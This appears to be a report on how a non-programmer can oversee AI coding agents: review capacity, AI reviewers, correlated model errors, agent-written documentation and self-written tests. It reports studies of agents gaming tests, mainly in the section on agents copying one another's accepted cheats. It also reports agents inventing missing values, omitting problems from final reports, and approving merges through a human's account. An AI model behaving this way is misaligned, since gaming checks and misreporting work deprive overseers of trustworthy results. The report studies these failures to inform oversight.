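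She could skip the code and check only what each change does, but that takes time too. Viktor Farcic, a programmer who runs a one-person operation with agents, works this way. In DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), he says he cares whether the software passes its tests and performs well, not how many lines it took. He still allows an hour for each feature, half to see whether it works and half to correct the agent. He gets through about five a night, and some pull requests wait for days. He estimates that he would need nineteen more people to handle a hundred a day. At his rate, the billing service would need eight reviewers, or perhaps fewer, since some of its changes are smaller than a feature.

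### How people review agents' work

Most measurements of human review come from public code repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had received no review. Only 16% had a human reviewer.

Agents' work isn't clearly neglected compared with people's. In repositories that had pull requests from both, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's work. A long discussion of an agent's pull request may therefore consist largely of instructions, which may help to explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four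 of five agents attract more comments than human ones.

Reviewers also seem to approve agents' changes more often as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories did not rise. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that the effect remains after allowing for the size of each change.

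Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, which is consistent with habituation. But nobody measured the quality of the agents' code over those months, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI wrote the code.

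However, in the data of Agarwal and colleagues, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the person who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether such a check counts as independent review or as self-review. Every review the billing operator does is of this kind.

Who can merge a change probably matters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests in repositories where agents had fixed slow code. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. But where the person running the agent could also merge its work, agents' fixes were accepted about as often as a maintainer's own. Outsiders may have been unfairly suspicious, or owners may have been too trusting. Acceptance rates alone can't show which.

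An owner may trust agents' code too much partly because it looks good. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that tidy formatting and code that seemed correct at first glance used to give reviewers confidence to merge. An agent produces both whether or not it has understood the task, so a reader who relies on them will accept a well-presented mistake, such as a refund function with a clear name, a neat explanation and the wrong formula.

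### An approval that nobody may have made

Adam Manji is technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that builds software for analyzing loans. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the company's rule that someone other than the author must approve every change to the main version. All 263 merges Manji examined from the first two weeks of October 2026 met the rule. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using his account.

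GitHub, the site that hosts the code, recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to agents, but he kept no record of which. A log of the billing operator's approvals would likewise be poor evidence that she had looked at any of the changes. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and accepting approvals only from accounts that no agent can use.

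One of the other two engineers lets agents read the changes line by line, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings before posting it. Manji notes that a person working this way may miss whatever the agents missed. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the change on its own added little. One of them found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine, although it had passed in the automatic checks.

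### Reading only the dangerous changes

An operator can review a new refund rule more closely than a new button color. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends that an AI examine every pull request while people judge whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. The billing operator could go further and read only changes that affect money, access to data or deletion. If these were a fifth of the total, she could read them in her four hours.

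This is a much better use of her time than skimming all 40, but someone has to sort the changes first. GitHub lets the owner of a codebase name files that nobody can change without a particular person's approval. To use this, she needs to know which files matter, and she would probably have to ask an agent. The list would also miss indirect effects. Suppose a file of general date tools contains a small function that counts the days in a month, and an agent corrects it. The change doesn't touch the refund code, but it alters every refund calculated with that function.

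She could instead sort changes by their effects. Before each merge, software could run the old and new versions on a copy of last month's invoices and list every amount that differed. She would review any change that caused an unexpected difference, whatever file it was in. She would need to know little about the code, but she must know what the amounts should be. The comparison also covers only situations that occurred that month. If no member paused a subscription, it would miss a fault affecting paused members.

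Either way, well over a fifth of changes to a billing service may be dangerous. Even if the operator reads code as well as the programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's data, which is optimistic, she will miss nearly half of the defects in the code she does read.

### How much an AI reviewer finds

A second AI can read all 6,000 lines every day. The agents described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* take about 20 minutes for an average review, and several reviews can run at once. Anthropic leaves approval to humans, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has an AI reviewer that approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems. According to Manji, approvals by GitHub's own AI reviewer can count toward the number of approvals a project requires since September 2026.

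*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures what AI reviewers miss. It traces bugs that programmers had fixed in 11 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then has AI reviewers examine those pull requests. Across 174 cases, the best systems found about a third of the known bugs. They did better on the most severe bugs, finding 46% and 49%.

All of these bugs got past whatever review people did at the time, so finding a third of them is more useful than it sounds. Kumar (2026) ran nearly the opposite test in *SWE-PRBench*, using 350 pull requests with problems that human reviewers had pointed out. Eight AI models found 15% to 31% of those problems, and did worse when given more of the surrounding code. Some of the problems were presumably matters of taste. Still, the two results suggest that people and AI models notice different things, which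 is a good reason to use both where a project has both.

Neither test used the best models of late 2026. The strongest model in *CR-Bench-v2* was GPT-5.2, and larger models did better than smaller ones, so current reviewers probably find more, though how much more is unknown.

The error rates of AI reviewers are also hard to determine. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but Anthropic sells the product, and a low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, yet the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. An operator who reads mostly sensible comments might conclude that the tool had checked her code thoroughly.

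A reviewer's wrong comments can also do damage when nobody can judge them. If a reviewer objects to the unexplained three-day delay before the service retries a declined card, a coding agent may remove the delay even if it is needed.

### Why independence matters

Two reviewers who each miss half of the serious faults, independently of each other, would together miss only a quarter, and three would miss an eighth. If the faults that one misses are harder than average for the others, they would together miss more than that.

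Engineers once had the same hope for whole programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 versions written separately at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable on its own, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

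*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains why the programmers made the same mistakes without copying from one another. Specifications are sometimes ambiguous, and people with similar training tend to misread them in the same way. The paper also cites later work by Hatton showing that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are related. But multiplying the versions' failure probabilities together is a mistake, because it assumes the failures are unrelated.

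AI models have even more in common than those programmers, because their makers train them on much of the same text. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. By one statistical measure, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

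If *m* is the share of faults that each of two reviewers misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, that gives the hoped-for 25%. With *r* = 0.56, it gives 39%, so the second reviewer would raise the share of faults found from 50% to 61%, rather than 75%. This is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues did not test code review, where the correlation could be higher or lower. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* notes that research on AI-written code has largely neglected the question.

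Buying the second AI reviewer from another company may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. In newer data from Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Google models did. Small open models shared few errors with the leading ones but were wrong much more often. Adding them to a panel of three leading models improved the majority decision on one set of questions and worsened it on another.

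### When agents see one another's cheating

The arithmetic so far treats the coding agents and their reviewers as separate. In a real project, though, agents read one another's accepted work, which can change how they behave.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each before running it. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code merely to satisfy the test, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly.

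Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents could also start cheating without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. An operator who lets changes merge automatically once the tests pass has set much the same rule, and her agents may well have that information.

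A reviewer helped, but less than its detection rate suggests. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat's code in the record, which showed it a way to pass. The code was nearly always labeled as rejected, but 59 of the 172 next agents still cheated.

Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat before anyone had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

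In these experiments, agents could pass only by cheating, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating happens in ordinary work. Agents in teams can also neglect problems for other reasons, such as diffusion of responsibility. But the billing service's codebase is also a shared record, and merging a change implicitly marks it as accepted. A bad change that gets past the reviewer may therefore do harm beyond its own faults, since later agents may copy the approach. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Hiding rejected work from other agents might also help, though nobody has tested that yet.

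### What a second model can add

An AI reviewer is clearly worth having for the billing operator. It will read code that she never will, and even a reviewer that finds a third of the bugs prevents a good deal of harm over 14,000 changes a year. Pereira and colleagues recommend that such reviewers assist people rather than decide on their own what to merge. She can follow that advice for a handful of changes a day, but the AI reviewer will in practice decide the rest.

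The operator can make a second AI's review more useful by giving it information that the coding agent did not produce. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes an invented company whose agents connect shops to accounting software. The agents copy a published example that wrongly records sales tax as revenue, and they take their expected results from the same example, so their output matches. A second model that checked the work against that example would also miss the error, but it could find the error if it had the accounting rules.

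Similarly, a reviewer that sees only the billing agent's code and summary may accept the double proration. If the operator also provides the gym's terms and one worked case, such as the $10 refund due after 20 days, the reviewer can run the code and find that it calculates $3.33 instead. She can write that case in a minute without programming, but she first has to decide what the refund should be.

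Review by a second model also can't give the operator the understanding that a human colleague gains from reviewing code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, partly because people were never very good at finding deep bugs. He cites Microsoft researchers who concluded that reviews were valuable mainly because they spread knowledge and made code easier to maintain. If they are right, handing review to an AI may let few extra bugs through, but no person gains the knowledge.

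Unless someone has written down the policy, a second model also cannot check whether the operator wanted the service to charge the extra $1.30.

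## Can documentation that the AI maintains restore understanding?

The billing operator could have her agents document her refund policy and everything else about how the service works. Agents write quickly, and they can update a document in the same pull request as the code it describes. If the documents were complete and accurate, she could look up the rule behind a charge instead of asking an agent to work it out from the code.

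Agents and the operator need different things from such documents, though. An agent starts each session with no memory of the project and needs facts for its task, such as which folder holds the refund code, which command runs the tests, and whether the database stores amounts in dollars or cents. The operator needs to judge whether a change makes sense and to explain a charge to a gym owner. A document could give an agent everything it needs without teaching her anything, so evidence about one reader may not apply to the other.

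### What agents read

The main documents for agents are context files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which agents read at the start of every session. They contain rules and typically also describe the project's layout and how to build and test it.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 recorded coding sessions, in which agents searched, read or wrote documentation 3,033 times. Context files and the agents' own working notes accounted for 60.5% of these events, while the reference manuals that programmers rely on accounted for 1.3%. These shares are approximate because an AI model did some of the sorting and nobody validated its labels. Gao and Chen saw no agent explicitly use a document to check whether code was right. When a pull request changed both code and documentation in several steps, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often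 as they changed the documentation first. Documentation written after the code describes what the agent has already built, including any mistakes.

Agents depend heavily on having the right facts. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update programs for software libraries that the researchers had invented. Without the libraries' rules, none of 154 attempts met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and the old code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

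How agents handled missing facts matters more to an operator than that result, which is unsurprising. In another set of tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every value that the agents needed. Only 17 of 46 runs ended with the agent reporting that it was blocked. In most of the others, the agent guessed or invented a value and carried on. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its runs, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. An operator who doesn't read code would see only a finished change unless the agent told her that something was missing.

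### A chemist's 26,000 lines of documents

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of documentation in a one-person project. Vasilopoulos, whose main background is in chemistry, directed Claude Code in building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation over 70 days of part-time work and 283 sessions. The agent wrote all the code and, under his direction, about 26,000 lines of documents, which he arranged in three tiers by how often agents need them.

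Every session loads the constitution, a file of about 660 lines. It contains naming rules, build commands, known failures, and a table that matches parts of the code to specialist agents. Before changing the network code, for instance, the main agent must consult the networking specialist. Each of the 19 specialists has its own file of instructions. More than half of the content in these files is facts about the project, including tables of past symptoms, causes and fixes. Vasilopoulos usually created a specialist after agents had failed repeatedly in one area. The last tier is a library of 34 documents, most of which cover a single part of the system. Agents search it when they need details.

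The most used document describes how the program saves a player's progress. Permanent data goes to disk, while temporary data stays in memory as the player moves between levels. If an agent confuses the two, a short-lived bonus can become permanent or a player's gold can vanish after a restart, and such errors are easy to miss. Agents used the 283-line document in 74 sessions over four weeks and added five features that involved saved data. Vasilopoulos reports no bugs related to saving in that time.

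Outdated documents misled agents at least twice. In one case, a document on combat still listed fields that an earlier change had replaced, so an agent used the old fields to calculate damage. The new code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos found both errors in the sessions where they were made, but he had to diagnose them himself. He now has a program that warns the agent when code has changed and the matching document hasn't. He spent one to two hours a week on upkeep, which an operator could manage.

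This is a single project without a comparison, and Vasilopoulos makes no causal claims. A careful developer might have avoided save bugs even without the document. Nearly all the evidence is also about the agents, since he wrote the documents for machines and didn't measure what he learned from them.

In one episode, Vasilopoulos read the documentation himself. Before a large change to how the program drops items for players to collect, he had an agent search for the relevant document, but none existed. The agent read about ten source files and described how that part worked. He then used the description to plan his changes before any agent changed the code. The generated document evidently helped someone who was not a software engineer think about a design, though he already knew what the program was supposed to do.

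At the same ratio of documents to code, the billing service would need about 73,000 lines of documents. If each line has ten words, the operator could read them all in about 50 hours. That's less than the 1,000 hours she would need to read the code at 300 lines an hour, but much of the text would be file and function names that mean little to her.

### OpenAI's documents folder

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for a product of about a million lines of code. A small team of engineers built it in five months without writing any of the code by hand. The team first put everything into one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code, gave every rule the same weight, and soon filled with outdated instructions that nobody could easily check.

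The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents. The file directs agents to a folder containing designs, product requirements, plans with decision logs, and quality grades for each part of the system. Automatic checks confirm that the documents have the right structure, link to one another and are up to date. An agent also regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code's behavior and opens pull requests to correct them.

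OpenAI says humans "may review pull requests, but aren't required to", and that agents had taken over almost all review. Agents often merged their own work. The engineers set priorities, turned users' feedback into criteria for accepting a feature, and checked the results. OpenAI doesn't report whether anyone checked the corrected documents against the code, or how often the documents were right.

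In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that all the measures OpenAI describes concern the internal quality of the code. She finds no account of how the team verified that the product works as intended. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The product had hundreds of internal users, so it evidently worked well enough for them, but OpenAI says it doesn't yet know whether such a system will remain coherent over years. The team organized its documents primarily for agents, and its members were professional engineers, so their experience is weak evidence about what an operator could learn from such a folder.

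Automatic repair also carries a risk for the billing service, because when a page and the code disagree, either could be wrong. Suppose a page gives the correct refund of $10 for a member who cancels after 20 days, but the code pays $3.33. An agent that updates the page to match the code would turn the bug into written policy and remove the operator's best chance of noticing it. This kind of update is right for a list of folders, but not for a page that states what customers were promised.

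### How accurate the documents are

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) is the largest check of context files against code. It covers 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, taken from 3,346 open-source projects. A program couldn't find 5.3% of these locations. Ghimire reviewed a random sample of the missing ones by hand, and only 42% were real errors. Many of the rest were examples or placeholders. That gives an estimated error rate of 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files written for people.

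The study also tracked claims that were initially correct, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 2.6% became outdated because the file or folder they referred to no longer existed. Of those, 61% were later corrected or removed, mostly in the same step that changed the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended, so people and agents tended to fix an outdated claim immediately or leave it for a long time.

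Rules were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian found 184 checkable dependency rules, which limit what other parts of the code or outside libraries a given part may use. The code already broke 33 of these rules on the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the violating code was older than the project's first context file. One project banned a library from its business code although 107 places already used it. Many such rules seem to describe the design a team wants without stating that it doesn't exist yet.

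This could mislead an operator as well as an agent. If a context file contains the rule "Card numbers never reach our database", she may repeat it to a gym owner as fact, when it's a goal an agent set during an unfinished cleanup.

The 2.2% figure is encouraging but limited. File locations are among the easiest details to keep right, because an agent that looks in the wrong folder won't find the file. A wrong description of how refunds work causes no such error. The projects also had a median of 36 contributors, any of whom might have noticed a mistake. Only a quarter of the context files showed signs of an agent's involvement when first added, though these had about the same share of missing locations as the rest.

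*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) found that 63.2% of 29,669 pull requests by agents changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for reorganized code. At the overall rate, about 25 of the billing service's 40 daily changes would leave the documentation unchanged.

Many of those changes may not have needed a documentation update, because a repair often restores the behavior the documentation already describes. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also had no comparable figures for human programmers, who are known for neglecting documentation too. Their data end in August 2025, and nearly two thirds of the pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex, so current agents may do better or worse. More worryingly, gaps tended to persist. After an agent had changed a file without updating any documentation,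 a later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days only 24% of the time, compared with 48% when the earlier change had included one.

### When agents follow the wrong document

An outdated document might do little harm if agents noticed that it conflicted with the code and followed the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 40 small projects. In each, the context file specified one convention while all the existing code used another. The agents Claude Code and Codex then had to add a feature.

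The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 of its runs, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu think the reason is that the agent's software presents the context file as an instruction and code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, even an outdated line in a context file ranks above the code.

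In the most troubling example for a billing service, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents code that stored amounts of money as whole cents and a written standard that called for floating-point numbers. The agents followed the standard. Programmers avoid using floating-point numbers for money because computers can only approximate most decimal fractions in that format. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3, and over many invoices such errors can shift a total by a cent. Storing whole cents avoids the problem.

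They repeated the comparison with other conventions, such as how to record times. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when a correct standard was present, 33% when they had only the code as an example, and 0% when the standard called for the worse form, so in this test a wrong document was worse than none. Xu and Wu found a partial exception when Claude Code chose how to store amounts of money, where it followed the outdated file less than half the time.

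Xu and Wu also tested a remedy. They added one sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code's conventions when documentation and code disagree, and to list every disagreement in its final reply. With that sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, no agent rewrote existing code, and the agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

The billing operator should probably use this sentence, but only for documents that describe the code. If she applied it to her refund policy, agents could copy the double proration into new features because the existing code already works that way. She could instead tell agents to follow the code on technical conventions and her policies on what customers pay, and to report any conflict to her. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

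Real outdated instructions can also do harm without damaging the code. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three such instructions from active projects and had two smaller Claude models repair bugs in 732 runs. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, and the agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the agents' software recorded it as a success because of how they had shortened the output. In 19 of the 40 runs by the stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

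The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug. But of the 133 runs in which they had used an outdated instruction, they mentioned it in their final report in only 21, and none corrected the file. Nobody had asked them to maintain documentation, so an explicit request might have changed that. Without one, the operator would see a successful repair and have no reason to suspect that the next agent would run into the same problem.

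### What people learn from AI explanations

Naur held that text can't contain the theory of a program, so he would not have expected any document to restore the operator's understanding. A document might still help her build part of that theory, and experiments can test whether it does.

The reasons behind a decision are the hardest part for an agent to supply. Storey (2026) points out in *Cognitive Tours* that the code often doesn't contain them, especially when they concern rejected ideas. Context files rarely include them either. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular code repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents came without a reason.

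If the operator asks why the service charges for a short overlap between two plans, an agent may make up a sensible-sounding reason, such as keeping billing fair. No good figures seem to exist on how often generated explanations contain invented reasons. Mohammadi and colleagues observed agents inventing missing values, which makes the risk plausible, though inventing a value is different from inventing a reason. The operator can reduce the risk by requiring agents to cite a dated record for every reason, and to write "reason unknown" when no such record exists.

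Even accurate explanations may teach people less than they expect. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 computer science students as they read pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For half of the pieces, they could ask an AI chatbot for explanations while reading. They then answered questions without it.

The explanations didn't measurably improve comprehension. Most scores were close to the maximum with or without them, so explanations might still help with harder code. To measure mental effort, White and colleagues had each student wear a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and timed how quickly the student pressed a button in response. Students were 11.2% slower when they had the chatbot, which indicates they were working harder, although they didn't report more effort. Some read the explanation instead of the code. The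 billing operator would nearly always have to do that, so she might gain more from explanations than these students did, but she would also be less able to notice a wrong one.

Tools that involve an expert have more promising evidence behind them. Storey describes LACY, which combines AI-generated material, expert-prepared tours of the code, and quizzes. An evaluation suggested that such guidance helps newcomers to a project, but the billing operator has no expert to prepare a tour. Storey also cites an attempt to generate tours with AI, which tended to produce repetitive explanations of small details.

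Storey's own tool leaves most of the writing to people. The user builds a map that connects customers' needs and design decisions to the code and tests, then arranges parts of it into a tour with commentary. Agents look for outdated entries and recent work missing from the map, then ask the user what she decided, why, and what else she considered. They draft text only on request, because Storey thinks people learn by working out the explanation themselves.

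Storey's record became inaccurate in one evening, although she is an expert on this problem and was working on a tool meant to prevent it. She made more than 20 changes with AI, including giving each team of her students a separate website and database, and recorded none of them in her map. The next day, an agent compared the changes with the map and found that the separate websites and databases contradicted an earlier decision that the project still listed as accepted. A colleague who joined that day would have read the opposite of what the code did.

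She found writing the explanation tedious but says it helped her when she returned to the project weeks later. This is one person's impression of her own tool, and she presents its benefits as a hypothesis. She plans to compare explanations written by people, by AI and by both together. So far, no experiment seems to have shown that AI-written explanations, diagrams or quizzes help an operator better understand a large system that agents built. They quite possibly do, particularly for someone who starts with almost no knowledge of the system, but there is much stronger evidence that documents help agents.

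### Documents an operator can check

The billing operator can't tell whether a description of the retry code is accurate, but she can check documents about what the service is supposed to do and what it does, because she knows the trade and can compare the documents with evidence outside the code.

| Document | How she can check it without reading code |
|---|---|
| Billing policies in plain language | Compare them with the terms her customers accepted |
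| Worked examples, such as the $10 refund | Do the sum by hand and compare it with real invoices |
| Definitions, such as whether a paused member has left | Choose the meaning, then count the members of one small gym |
| Log of decisions and reasons | Write or dictate each reason when she makes the decision |
| List of companies that receive customer data | Compare it with her accounts, contracts and bills |
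| Instructions for halting charges | Follow them on a copy of the service |

These checks have gaps. An agent could send customer data to a free service that never appears on a bill, and the code can do something different from what a correctly written policy says. But a set of documents like this might be only a few dozen pages, so she could read it all. She could leave the rest to agents and have ordinary software check what it can, such as whether the folders exist and whether the test command runs any tests.

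She also needs to control changes to these pages. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a prototype that shows a person each proposed change to an agent's long-term notes in plain language and saves only what the person approves. In an illustrative example, a developer adding a payment method sees two conflicting rules, one for storing money as whole cents and one for decimal dollars, and keeps the first. The operator could similarly let agents propose changes to her policies but not make them. But she would have to understand each proposal, and the choice between cents and decimal dollars looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that storing dollars as floating-point numbers can cause rounding errors.

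Documents alone won't show the operator how much she understands. The practitioners whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed suggest regular audits, such as picking files that change often and testing whether two engineers can explain each one. The operator has no engineers, but she could test her own predictions. She might pick ten situations, such as a member who pauses mid-month, switches plan and then cancels, write down what she expects the service to charge, and then run them on a copy of the service. Each wrong prediction would alert her, before a gym owner noticed, to an error in the code, the documents or her own understanding.

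## Can tests that the AI writes for its own code be trusted?

The operator's morning screen shows whether the billing service's tests passed. Agents wrote nearly all of those tests, usually in the same session as the code. How far the operator can trust a pass therefore depends on how the agents decided what the correct results were.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and an expected result, and the part that states the expected result is called the test oracle. Inputs are easy to produce, but the expected result has to come from a person or a source that specifies what the code should do. It can't come from the code itself, because the test exists to check that code. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

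Suppose an agent writes a test for the refund code that prorates twice. For a $30 plan canceled after 20 days, it works out from the code that the service refunds $3.33. If it has no written policy to check, it may assume this is the intended amount and write a test that expects $3.33. That test will then pass every day.

A year later a gym owner complains, and an agent corrects the code so that it pays $10. The test now fails, with an error message that shows only that the result was $10 instead of $3.33. The agent may realize that the test is wrong, or it may conclude that it has broken something and undo the correction. If the operator lets changes merge only when every test passes, the old test will block the correct code.

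*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this a fault-enforcing test. The problem predates AI models, since older tools such as EvoSuite also generate tests by recording whatever a program currently does. Such tests are useful when the program is right, because they reveal later changes in its behavior.

Models don't always copy the code, though. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 real bugs in Java projects, each with a test that developers had written to expose it. They removed the expected result from each test and asked two older models, GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, to supply a new one. When the models could see the whole faulty class (a unit of Java code), about 54% of their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, as they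 should. But the developers had already chosen inputs that exposed each bug, and an agent testing its own code would have to find such inputs itself.

### Tests that protect faults

Charoosaei and colleagues measured what happens without that help, using 145 pull requests from three established Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. They made 60,780 mutations in and around the changed code, then kept only those that the project's existing tests missed but an AI model could write a test to detect. Each remaining mutation was a fault that could have been merged unnoticed.

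Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote tests for the faulty code. The researchers gave it that code and the version from before the pull request, but never the correct new version. It had to write a test that ran the changed lines, and could revise it for up to six rounds. The researchers ran each finished test on both the faulty and the correct code, and used the results to sort the tests into four classes.

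| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy example, the mutation reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the model wrote a test requiring that error.

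The rule for accepting tests explains part of this result. Existing tools keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. A test that reveals a fault has to fail on that code, so the tools revise it or throw it away. Charoosaei and colleagues also had the model revise its tests until they passed, but they kept the last attempt if it still failed after the final round. All the fault-revealing tests in the table are these failed last attempts. Under the usual rule there would have been none, and by the study's counts, 11% to 29% of the accepted tests would have been fault-enforcing. An agent that keeps working until all the tests pass follows much the same rule.

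Most of the bad tests also persisted. The researchers followed 2,480 faults, each paired with a test that enforced it, through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. In nearly all the other cases, someone had rewritten the faulty code for other reasons. Only seven tests came to detect their fault.

In another simulation, the researchers let faults from many pull requests build up in one codebase, up to 24 at a time. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them. The developers' tests caught 14% to 30%, counting only faults that a test could detect individually. The researchers call this simulation deliberately adverse because it assumes that faulty pull requests keep arriving and that nobody checks the generated tests.

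The faults were small and artificial, and the results may differ for real misunderstandings. A current model might question suspicious code more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The researchers suggest it could also do so less often, because a stronger model may be better at following instructions, and the instruction here was to produce a passing test. Nobody has repeated the study with the best models of late 2026.

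### How much agents' tests check

The weak tests in that study ran the faulty code without detecting the fault. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for a more basic weakness in the changes that five coding agents had made to test files in public projects. Of 86,156 such changes, 80.2% added either no check of the result or only a weak one, such as confirming that a function returned something.

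That figure exaggerates the problem. When an agent adds a few lines to an existing test file, the file may already contain strong checks that don't appear in the change. Among new files, which give a fairer picture, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and Codex accounted for 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent as it was more than a year ago.

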